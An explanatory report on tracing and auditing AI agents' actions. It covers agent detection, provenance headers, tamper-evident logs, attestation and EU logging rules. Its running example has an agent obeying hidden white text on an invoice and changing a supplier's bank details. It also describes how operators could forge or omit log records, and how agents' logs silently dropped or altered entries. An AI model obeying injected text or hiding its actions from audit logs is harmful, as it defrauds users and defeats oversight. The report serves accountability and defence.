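The way the new account number was entered might be better evidence, but it could still be ambiguous. If the page's script had recorded that all the digits appeared at once, with no key presses, that would fit several agents, but also a careful employee who copied the number from an invoice to avoid mistyping it. The company would also need to have been recording such details before the dispute, since it couldn't recover them afterwards.

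### How rare agents are

Even a very good detector produces many false alarms if most visitors are people. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100,000 sessions, and its detector flags 99% of agent sessions (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | If 5% of sessions are agents | If 0.5% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 5,000 | 500 |
| Human sessions | 95,000 | 99,500 |
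| Agents flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| People flagged | 950 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 33% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but two out of three flagged sessions in the second belong to people because people account for far more of the sessions there.

The Massachusetts study also tested too few people to establish a false-positive rate as low as 1%. Its classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 10% of people would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. At a 10% rate, the service in the second column would flag 9,950 people along with 495 agents.

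A flag is more likely to be correct when other evidence already points to an agent. If there was a 50% chance, based on the employer's records, that the agent had changed the account number, a flag from the detector in this example would raise that chance to 99%, provided that the detector's errors were independent of those records.

### People who are wrongly flagged

False alarms don't affect everyone equally. Many blind people navigate pages with a screen reader and keyboard, so they produce little or no mouse movement. Someone who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once. Both patterns resemble behaviour that detectors associate with agents. None of the studies above reports results for people who use assistive technology, and there seem to be no published figures on how often detectors flag them. Because these people use the same tools every day, a detector that flags them once may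 do so repeatedly, so a second flag adds little evidence that the user is an agent.

*FP-Inconsistent* (2024), which looks for contradictions between a browser's headers and its other details, wrongly flagged a small share of real users, and some privacy tools could trigger these false positives. The paper suggests showing a CAPTCHA instead of blocking the visitor, then remembering the result in a cookie so that the person rarely has to repeat the test.

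Showing a CAPTCHA is gentler than blocking, but it is a poor choice for disabled users. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019) objects that these tests ask people to do what they are least able to do, such as asking deaf people to transcribe audio. Screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHA as the most problematic item on the web in a 2023–24 survey, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025). Two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested passed every defence on their sites, including the CAPTCHAs, so a service that relies on such a test could exclude blind users while still admitting agents.

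Detection also reduces the privacy of people it never flags, because the site has to record how everyone types and moves. Kang and colleagues cite research on more than 150,000 users in which browsing behaviour removed 78–85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a session.

### What a site can do with a flag

A flag is good enough for steps that do little harm if the flag is wrong. The site can limit how many requests a visitor makes per minute, hold an unusual change until someone confirms it by an accessible method, or ask an investigator to look at the session. It can also estimate how much of its traffic comes from agents. One reason to do so is advertising. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Amazon said it had to identify automated traffic before billing advertisers. An estimate of the total may be enough for that,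 even if Amazon can't tell which customers used an agent.

A flag can't prove that an AI, rather than the named user, took an action. The detector may have mistaken the user for a program, or correctly recognised a program that contained no AI. Even if the session was flagged correctly, the flag doesn't show who made a particular change within it, or on whose instruction. The lack of a flag is no more reliable as evidence that the user acted, since Choudhary and colleagues' two-label detectors missed up to 39% of agent sessions.

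## Headers that carry provenance between systems, and their limits

A detector can suggest that an agent took part in a visit, but an investigator usually has to combine logs from several organisations to find out what the agent did and for whom. In the supplier case, these would come from the agent's provider and the accounting company. Such logs could be much easier to match with provenance headers, which are fields sent with a request or response that identify where it came from or what produced it.

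### Matching logs without a shared identifier

An investigator can sometimes match two logs by time and content. If the provider's transcript shows an agent typing an unusual account number at 10:42, and the accounting log shows the same number arriving then, the two entries almost certainly describe the same event.

This is less reliable on a busy day. Suppose several agents make forty changes to supplier records between 10:40 and 10:45, all under one service account. Suppose also that the provider's clock runs a minute ahead of the accounting company's, and that a privacy filter has masked every account number in the provider's log. The investigator could narrow the change down to a group of runs but couldn't tell which run made it.

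The longer the delegation chain, the more logs there are to match. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each company may have an accurate log of its own part, but the user can't tell which agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

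### How Trace Context passes an identifier

Software engineers already had a similar problem inside large web services, where one click can set off work in dozens of separate programs. W3C (2019), the web's main standards body, describes distributed tracing as a way to follow a single interaction through all of them. At first each tracing tool used its own header. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, says traces broke where a request passed from one tool to another, and routers and messaging systems didn't automatically forward these non-standard headers.

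W3C's *Trace Context* (2019) defined a common header, "traceparent", and became a finished standard in early 2020. The documentation for Dapr, a program that connects the parts of an application, gives this example in Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Determines how to read the rest |
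| Trace ID | Begins "0af7" | Identifies the whole interaction |
| Parent ID | Begins "b7ad" | Identifies the step that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | Indicates that the sender may have recorded the step |

The identifiers pass from program to program like this:

1. The first program creates a trace ID and an ID for its own step, and sends both with its request.
2. The second program logs the trace ID and records the first program's step as the parent of its own.
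3. Before it calls a third program, the second replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own step. It leaves the trace ID unchanged.

Someone who collects the logs can search for the trace ID to find every step, then use the parent IDs to arrange the steps in a tree. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later edition, recommends generating the trace ID at random. Because the ID has 128 bits, two tasks are then very unlikely to share one.

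If the accounting company had logged a trace ID with the changed bank details, the provider could have found the right run with one search, even on the busy day. OpenTelemetry spans already use trace IDs, so many agent developers could pass them on with little extra work. But traceparent has no field for the employee, the agent or the agent's permissions. It links related log entries, and the investigator still depends on what each company chose to log.

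### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, propose extending this kind of tracing to identity, delegation and permissions. Under their architecture, the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part of an interaction, so an auditor doesn't have to trust a single observer. The service records the request as it arrived rather than relying on the agent's report. The records are kept in a separate audit store because an agent's own log can be useful but isn't enough to settle a dispute with a third party.

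The architecture has four types of record.

| Record type | What it captures | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The employee's request |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The change to the bank details |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The invoice agent letting a records agent edit supplier 2207 until 10:46 |
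| Authorization transition | A change in the agent's permissions and what triggered it | The employee's approval, which adds editing to reading |

Authorization transition records would add information about authority and approval, which the log formats discussed earlier covered least well. An auditor could replay the records to work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:42, even if the employee had since changed departments.

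To connect the records, the agent would send identifying details with each request. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest six HTTP headers for this, shown here for a version of the supplier case in which the agent uses the accounting company's API.

| Proposed header | Value in the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Audit-Trace-ID | trace-61c |
| Audit-Parent-ID | act-002, the agent's record of the call |
| Audit-Actor | invoice-agent/run-8841 |
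| Audit-On-Behalf-Of | employee@buyer.example |
| Audit-Delegation-Chain | employee@buyer.example, invoice-agent/run-8841 |
| Audit-Auth-State | auth-004, the permissions in force |

A single Audit-Context header could carry the same details, or the authorisation server could put them in the access token. The three parties might then hold these records:

| Field | The employee's software | The agent | The accounting service |
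|---|---|---|---|
| Record | int-001 | act-002 | svc-003 |
| Trace | trace-61c | trace-61c | trace-61c |
| Parent | None | int-001 | act-002 |
| Time | 10:39 | 10:42 | 10:42 |
| Actor | The employee | Run 8841 | Run 8841 |
| On behalf of | Not needed | The employee | The employee |
| Event | "Update this supplier's bank details from the invoice" | Call to change supplier 2207 | Old and new account numbers |

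The investigator can start from the false number in svc-003, follow its parent to the agent's call, and follow the call's parent to the employee's request. The investigator can then answer most of the five questions without guessing about clocks or account names.

It still doesn't lead to the invoice. The agent should have made another action record when it read the invoice, but in Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, an action's parent is the interaction that motivated it. The records of the read and the save would both point to the employee's request, with no link between them. The investigator would find the invoice because the record of the read has the same trace ID, and would then have to compare the invoice's text with the false number. Whoever wrote the white text wouldn't appear as an actor in any record, since nobody delegated authority to them.

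The proposed headers could also help where delegated tokens can't. In the original supplier case, the agent used the employee's session cookie, which can't also identify the agent. A browser could send audit headers with the cookie, and the accounting company could log them without changing how its users sign in. Sweeney had asked for guidance on delegation chains that pass through cookies and API keys, but none of the work items in the September draft mentions either.

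In the draft's text, a token's "sub" claim identifies the user, as in the token exchange described earlier, but in the sample token it identifies the agent. A service that followed the text but received a token like the sample would log the agent as its own principal. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and encodings as placeholders, so this is easy to fix, but it shows why companies shouldn't build on the examples yet.

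### The proposal's standing at the IETF

The architecture is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. The current version dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. Its intended status is "informational", so even if the IETF published it, separate standards would have to define the records and headers.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss whether a topic needs a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, which estimated attendance at about 100. Birkholz circulated a draft charter the same month (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). Under it, the group would define record formats and protocol extensions but not auditing policies, so companies would still have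 to decide which actions to record and for how long.

One early reader, Thomas Fossati, saw considerable overlap between the proposal and the work of at least four IETF groups, including those for OAuth and workload identity. He called this both good and bad, since the proposal reuses existing parts where it can, but several groups could end up defining the same field differently.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, shortly before its Vienna meeting, and the request's public history gives no reason.

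The subject got a session at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The IETF's agenda allowed 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were to cover auditing for consumers, for companies that set up cloud services, and for audio and text conversations. No minutes seem to have been published as of early December, so it is unclear whether participants supported a working group. The IETF's steering group, not the BoF, decides whether to create one.

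### Marks on content

Other provenance marks serve a different purpose from the audit headers. They describe how someone made a piece of content, such as a web page, a photograph or a section of code. These marks are further along than the headers, at least for images and code.

*AI Content Disclosure Header*, an individual Internet-Draft from 2025, proposes an AI-Disclosure header for web responses. A website could use it to declare that AI had produced or modified a page, and to name the model and whoever reviewed the result. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

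The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has published a specification for manifests since 2022. A manifest is a signed record, usually stored inside a file, that lists how someone created and edited the content. It includes a hash of the content so a reader can detect later changes. Adobe's editing programs, OpenAI's image generator and some cameras already attach manifests, but the specification does not require anyone to use them.

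Programmers can record AI assistance more simply, by adding a line to the message that accompanies each commit, a saved set of changes to a program's source code. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author by default. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent and model version, and forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies their right to submit the code. These conventions are specific to each tool or project. The version-control program Git treats the lines as ordinary text, so anyone preparing a commit can leave them out.

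None of these marks shows who took an action. A letter to the supplier could correctly carry a mark for AI-generated content if an agent drafted it, even though the employee read and sent it. If instead the employee writes the letter and an agent sends it to the wrong company, the letter has no AI mark, even though the mistake was an AI-initiated action. Similarly, an "Assisted-by" line shows that AI helped write a code change, but the person or agent that later installed the change on a live server may have had nothing to do with writing it.

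A C2PA manifest comes closest to an action record, because it can list individual edits and the software that made them. But it covers only what happened to the file it describes. If the fraudulent invoice had a manifest, it might show which program created the invoice, and perhaps that someone edited it afterwards. This would help investigators trace the forger, but it wouldn't show who copied the number into the accounting application.

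Many actions also leave no content to mark. A payment, a deleted folder or a changed permission is recorded as an entry in a service's database. Marks on content help people who read or reuse it, but an investigator who wants to know who acted needs an activity log.

### False and missing headers

An unsigned audit header is no more reliable than a User-Agent string. An ordinary script could name an AI agent as the actor, and an agent's operator could name the user instead of the agent. A malicious operator could also start a new trace just before a harmful step, so that a search for the original trace ID would miss that step.

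A digital signature solves part of this problem. Operators that use Web Bot Auth could include the audit headers among the signed parts of a request, which would tie the headers to the operator's key and prevent anyone from changing them undetected in transit. But the signature would still verify if the operator had named the wrong employee in a header.

A request may contain two copies of the delegation chain. The authorisation server signs the copy in the access token's nested "act" claims, while the list in the header is a lighter copy for tracing. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method for reconciling the two to a later specification. Until that specification exists, a service that finds a difference should log both copies and rely on the token.

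Headers can also be lost in transit. A request often passes through a firewall, a content delivery network and a gateway before it reaches the application, and any of these may drop a header it doesn't recognise. The loss can be hard to notice because tracing software may generate a replacement. Dapr, for example, creates a new trace ID when a request arrives without one. An investigator would then see two traces that each look complete, with no sign that they belong to the same request.

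Putting the audit details in the access token offers some protection against this, because a gateway that removed the token would normally cause the request to fail, and someone would notice and fix it. An agent that uses a cookie instead of a token can't carry the details this way.

A header that arrives intact is still useless if the service doesn't log it. Most services that ignore audit headers will probably do so because storing them costs money and brings little direct benefit, but others may have something to hide. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service refusing to record what happened.

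In the supplier case, the agent's record act-002 would then have no matching record at the accounting company. That could mean the company kept no record, had deleted it, or never received the request. The agent's record is evidence that the agent attempted the change, but the investigator would need something else, such as the supplier's current bank details, to show that the change succeeded.

### Shared work and colluding operators

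The proposed Audit-Actor header names one current actor, but a person and an agent may both contribute to a request. Suppose an agent fills in a supplier's name, address and account number, and an employee corrects the address before clicking Save. Naming the employee as the actor is accurate for the final action but hides that the agent supplied the account number. Naming the agent would wrongly attribute the corrected address and the click to it.

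The delegation chain lists who passed authority to whom, not who filled in each field. The browser or application would have to record the edits separately, for example with an action record for the agent's entries and an interaction record for the employee's correction. If the employee takes over the tab at 10:41 and the browser keeps sending the agent's name, all parties' records will agree in wrongly attributing the employee's actions to the agent.

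Content labels have this weakness too. An "Assisted-by" line in a commit doesn't identify which code came from the model. A developer may add the same label whether the coding agent wrote three lines and the developer wrote three hundred, or the reverse.

Matching records are strong evidence only if different parties made them. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow one organisation to take on several roles, and this will probably be common. When Gemini in Chrome sends a message through Gmail, Google supplies the browser that takes the instruction, the agent that acts on it and the service that receives the request. Three matching records would show only that Google's systems were consistent. Even if nobody is dishonest, one software fault could put the same error in all three.

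If the operators conspire, they can write a complete and consistent false history. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture doesn't solve collusion across all roles. An independent audit store makes collusion harder, as does registering records with an outside log when they are made, because the conspirators then have to agree on their story before the dispute. Under another option in the draft, each agent may run its own audit store instead of using an independent one, and send copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This saves a separate connection and gives each side a copy, but it requires more trust in the companies that run the agents.

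The supplier case is better placed than most because the employer, the agent's provider and the accounting company are separate businesses. The provider might prefer a record that puts the employee at fault, and the employer might prefer one that puts the agent at fault, but the accounting company has little reason to help either.

### Following a person across services

A trace ID that lets an investigator join logs also lets other people join them. Suppose a disabled person asks an agent to find an affordable flat near a hospital. The agent sends the same trace ID to a letting agency, a credit-checking company and a clinic. Any two of them could compare logs and discover they had dealt with the same person. If the agent also sent the person's name in Audit-On-Behalf-Of, these organisations could connect this task with earlier ones.

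Flanagan worries about traceability work for this reason, and notes how much effort has already gone into limiting the tracking of people across websites. Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise the problem, pointing out that the audit details in a request reveal that a larger task exists, roughly how big it is, how its steps fit together and who took part earlier. They add that people already use the same kind of data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and look for weaknesses to attack.

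W3C members discussed the privacy of Trace Context, the earlier standard, in November 2018, but Doty (2020) sent a follow-up only after the standard was finished, and apologised for missing the comment period. By contrast, the audit proposal already has a privacy section, though its headers have not yet been agreed.

That section's first remedy is to give each service a different identifier. The letting agency might log the task as A7 and the clinic as Q3, and only the agent's audit store would hold the list linking them. The agency and the clinic could then no longer match their logs by identifier, though a name or email address in the request would still identify the person. An organisation could similarly protect its staff by replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves its network.

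As with the employee pseudonyms discussed earlier, an investigator would depend on whoever keeps the list. In a chain of five organisations, the investigator might need help from each in turn, and one refusal would end the search.

Hashes protect a record's content rather than its identifiers. The agent's provider could keep the conversation in its own store and put only a hash of it in the shared records. Others would not see the conversation unless the provider later disclosed it, and they could then use the hash to check that it was the original. As with the account numbers discussed earlier, someone may be able to guess short content from its hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn that registering a hash in an outside log still reveals that an interaction took place and when. That alone may be sensitive for someone contacting a clinic or a lawyer.

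The third remedy is to encrypt the shared identifier so that only a named auditor can read it. Each service would store the encrypted value, and the auditor could decrypt the values from several services to join their logs. The agent would have to send each service a different encrypted value, because the letting agency and the clinic could match identical values as easily as the original identifier.

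Encryption gives an auditor the whole trail without letting the services search each other's logs, so it is probably the best of the three for serious disputes. It also makes the auditor's key very valuable to a thief, and if the auditor loses the key, nobody can read the identifiers. The sender has to name the auditor before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute or who will be in it. The unpaid supplier took no part in the request that changed its bank details, so the agent would have had no particular reason to choose an auditor who would act for the supplier.

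## How to show that a log has not been altered

Whoever holds a log can usually change it, and in the supplier case both the agent's provider and the employer may have a motive to do so. The provider may want to hide that its agent followed instructions written in white text on an invoice. The employer may have had no approval rule for bank details and may want to hide that. A tamper-evident log doesn't stop either of them from editing a record, but it lets someone else detect the edit.

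Many agents' logs lack even ordinary protection. Operating systems restrict which programs can write to their log folders, and Linux can make a file append-only, so programs can add lines but not change old ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Restricting access would stop the tool, but an administrator could lift the restriction and alter the log.

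### Building a hash chain

The hashes that some logs store in place of content can also link records together. They come from a cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which produces 256 bits from any input. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the logging program computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

```
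h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the program starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. The agent's log of the supplier change might have three records (these hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones):

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | New hash |
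|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40, read the invoice | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 10:42, saved account number ending 4471 | 3fa9 | b20c |
| 3 | 10:43, told the employee the task was finished | b20c | 71d4 |

Suppose the provider later edits record 2 so that the agent appears to have saved the supplier's real account number. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. Record 1 still gives 3fa9, but record 2 now gives e85b instead of b20c. Because e85b goes into the next calculation, record 3 gives 04f7 instead of 71d4, even though its text is the same.

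The provider can try to cover this up by replacing the stored hashes too. The auditor's checks then come out as follows:

| What the provider replaces | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Final hash against a copy kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of record 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The text and hash of record 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The text of record 2 and the hashes of records 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

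In the last row, the chain is consistent again, because anyone can compute a hash. Signing the records wouldn't prevent this, since the provider normally holds its own signing key. Someone other than the provider therefore has to keep a recent hash. If the employer received 71d4 at 10:45, the provider can't produce different records that lead to the same hash. It can still rewrite anything it logged after it last sent out a hash, so it should send hashes often.

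### Merkle trees and short proofs

A chain is an awkward way to prove that a long log contains one particular record. The provider would have to hand over every later record, including other customers' records, so that the auditor could recompute the final hash.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. To show that the tree contains a record, the provider supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the other hashes needed to get from that record to the root. In a log of eight records, the proof for record 8 has three hashes:

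1. the hash of record 7
2. the combined hash of records 5 and 6
3. the combined hash of records 1 to 4

The auditor hashes record 8, joins the result with each of these in turn, hashing each time, and checks that the final value matches the root.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A related consistency proof shows that a later tree contains all of an earlier one unchanged. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (2026) defines a common format for both kinds of proof. As with a chain, someone other than the log's holder has to keep the root.

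### Transparency services

A transparency service is a separate organisation that keeps an append-only log for others and proves what the log contains. The idea comes from web security, where *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The plan is for browsers eventually to refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log them all.

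Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend this approach to other signed statements. Their design, known as SCITT, became an IETF standard in June 2026. Applied to an agent's log, it could work like this:

1. The agent's provider signs a statement containing a record, or only the record's hash if the content is sensitive.
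2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules for registration.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. An auditor checks the statement and receipt, without having to contact the service.

The service must show everyone the same log. Otherwise it could give the employer a history that includes the agent's change and give a court one that doesn't. Auditors can catch this by comparing their receipts and logs. The provider can also register a statement with several services.

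The standard's examples, such as lists of the components in a program, come from software supply chains. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft, cites other drafts that apply SCITT to agents' actions, including one in which an independent custodian holds the log.

A receipt does not prove that a statement is true or that the log is complete. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an issuer can register a false statement, or register some statements and withhold others. The order of registration may also differ from the order of events. If an approval appears in the log before the save it was supposed to authorise, the save may still have happened first and its record reached the service late.

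The accounting company could partly remedy this by adapting the browser rule for certificates and refusing any agent's change that arrives without a receipt. Providers would then have to register these changes. But the rule wouldn't cover the agent's reading of the invoice, because that involves no request to the accounting company. It also wouldn't cover an undeclared agent working in the employee's session.

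### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a prototype and measures the overhead. Each record has eight fields, covering details including the action the model proposed, any human approval, what changed, and who delegated the task. One field holds hashes of the documents the agent consulted, such as the invoice.

The recorder links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then joins the batch's root, M_t, to the value for the previous batch:

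```
R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})
```

It publishes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Companies in a dispute therefore don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust with the hashes. The records stay with the operator. If the optional encryption is on, each record has its own key, so the operator can decrypt selected records for an auditor without revealing the others.

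The researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of changes that each version of the system detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
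| Present a second, conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final record because no later record contained its hash. The perfect scores depend on the auditor having genuine copies of the published or stored hashes. If an intruder cuts records off the end of the log before the recorder publishes anything about those records, the auditor can detect it only with a copy on another machine.

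Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), about 27 more than the 20.3 for the plain log, although the paper describes the whole 48 as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. If the agent took one action per second, the operator could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log.

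Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the prototype only with plain logging, not with simpler alternatives such as a timestamping service. They accept that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. A company that already has an outside auditor it trusts probably doesn't need a blockchain.

### Halo-record

A developer can get a simpler version of this today. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that logs an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. The package had about 5,300 lines of Python in August, few enough for a customer to inspect. Like the Agent Audit Trail draft, it stores hashes instead of the raw arguments, but it adds redacted summaries. Kuan said most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

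A company that holds its own Halo log can delete a day of embarrassing records and recompute the hash chain. To expose this, Halo-record supports a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service.

The package's page, *halo-record*, overstates what the witness can do by presenting it as a way to prove that a log is complete. If the witness stored a count of 500 on Monday, a log with 480 records on Tuesday has lost some. But if the agent never logged the supplier change, the count and the hash will both still match.

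### Remote attestation

Remote attestation instead checks what software was running on the computer. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among three parties. An attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how this can work for an agent:

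1. The hardware loads the agent's program into an enclave, an isolated area of the computer, and computes a hash of the program's code.
2. The program runs and asks the hardware for an attestation document.
3. The hardware puts the code hash into the document, along with a hash of the program's input and output, and signs it with a protected key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the code hash with that of the published program.

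Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a similar method on a security chip emulated in software. The checking program accepted a genuine result, flagged a changed model, and rejected a reused attestation and a forged outcome. The "model" was also only a stand-in value, so the test shows that the steps work together but not how secure real hardware would be.

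In the supplier case, attestation could show that the provider had run the version of the agent it claimed. The check would pass, because the genuine agent obeyed the white text. As Sokolov points out, attestation does not show whether an action was authorised. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to go further by attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its assigned job. Even this might have missed the false number, because the agent's job was to change the supplier's bank details.

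Attestation could help with missing records, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it to show that the gateway handling an agent's tool calls is running unmodified code, which would make it harder for an operator to bypass the recorder. They haven't built this yet.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its records since the program wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every action it was supposed to record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

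Zhao and colleagues also prove that no check of the agent's log alone can rule out such a gap. The argument compares two possible histories:

- An agent makes three permitted changes and logs all of them.
- An agent makes the same three changes and logs them, then makes a fourth, forbidden change and leaves it out.

The records, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, as are any copies of the hashes held by a witness. An auditor with only this evidence can't tell the two cases apart, so they can't safely conclude that every change was permitted. Disproving that claim is easier, because one proven violation is enough.

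In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used aider, a coding agent, to demonstrate the problem. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the program omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a separate record, outside aider's control, of the traffic between the program and the model. This record revealed the omission or insertion in every run.

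Logs can lose information without any sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of another coding agent, SWE-agent, refused tool calls that the model had requested and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Nothing in the resulting logs indicated a gap. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

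Comparing a log with an outside record is a much better way to detect alterations than reading the log carefully. In one test, a panel of people identified 37% of the altered logs by reading them. One AI model identified 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine ones. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing each log with an outside record found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days.

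Software that exports a log should therefore state what period the export covers and whether it is complete. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that software that can't determine whether an export is complete must report it as incomplete. The developers had to correct their own system on this point.

An unaltered log can also contain entries that were wrong when they were written. If the program recorded the hidden text as part of the employee's request, the hash chain would preserve that error. The chain also does not show that the action was permitted. The agent's own software may have written an entry that reads "approved by employee", so an auditor would need the authorisation server's record to confirm the approval.

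### Who should hold the log

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes deployers responsible for protecting logs from tampering. They are well placed to do it, but a deployer may also be a party to the dispute. Each possible holder could hide something different:

| Who holds the log | What the holder could hide | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Any action it doesn't record, or any record a malicious tool overwrites | Records from the operating system or the receiving service |
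| The operating system | Events that a local administrator deletes | A copy sent to another machine |
| The employer | A missing approval rule, or an employee's part in the change | The provider's transcript |
| The agent's provider | That its agent obeyed the white text, or received a command nobody had asked for | The invoice and the accounting log |
| The accounting company | A fault in its own application | The agent's record of what it sent |
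| A witness that stores only hashes | Tampering by the log's holder, if the two collude | A second witness |

A witness takes few resources to run and receives little information about the employee's work, but it can't supply a record that the holder has lost or never made. For every deployment, Zhao and colleagues recommend assigning a second system, such as a gateway or authorisation server, to record each type of consequential action, and regularly comparing its records with the agent's.

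The accounting company could act as both witness and second writer. If the agent sent the latest hash of its log with each request, the accounting company could store that hash beside the new account number. If the provider later altered anything it had logged before 10:42, the log would no longer match the stored hash. If the provider left out the save itself, the accounting company's record of the change would reveal the omission. But if the agent had never logged the text of the invoice, the accounting company would have no record showing that it was missing.

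## What the law requires to be logged or disclosed

Services have no general legal duty to store a hash of an agent's log beside each change the agent makes, and most records of agents' actions exist because a business chose to keep them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general logging duty, but it covers only some AI systems, and its logging rules don't apply until December 2027. American law has no close equivalent. The best-known American dispute, Amazon's case against Perplexity, is about whether an agent may use a website without identifying itself.

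### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the supplier case, the deployer would be the employer, whereas Chan and colleagues used "deployer" for the company that operates the agent.

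According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

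Article 12 specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not require a log to name the agent instance, the principal or the agent's permissions, or to make later changes detectable. A log could therefore comply with Article 12 and leave most of the investigator's five questions unanswered.

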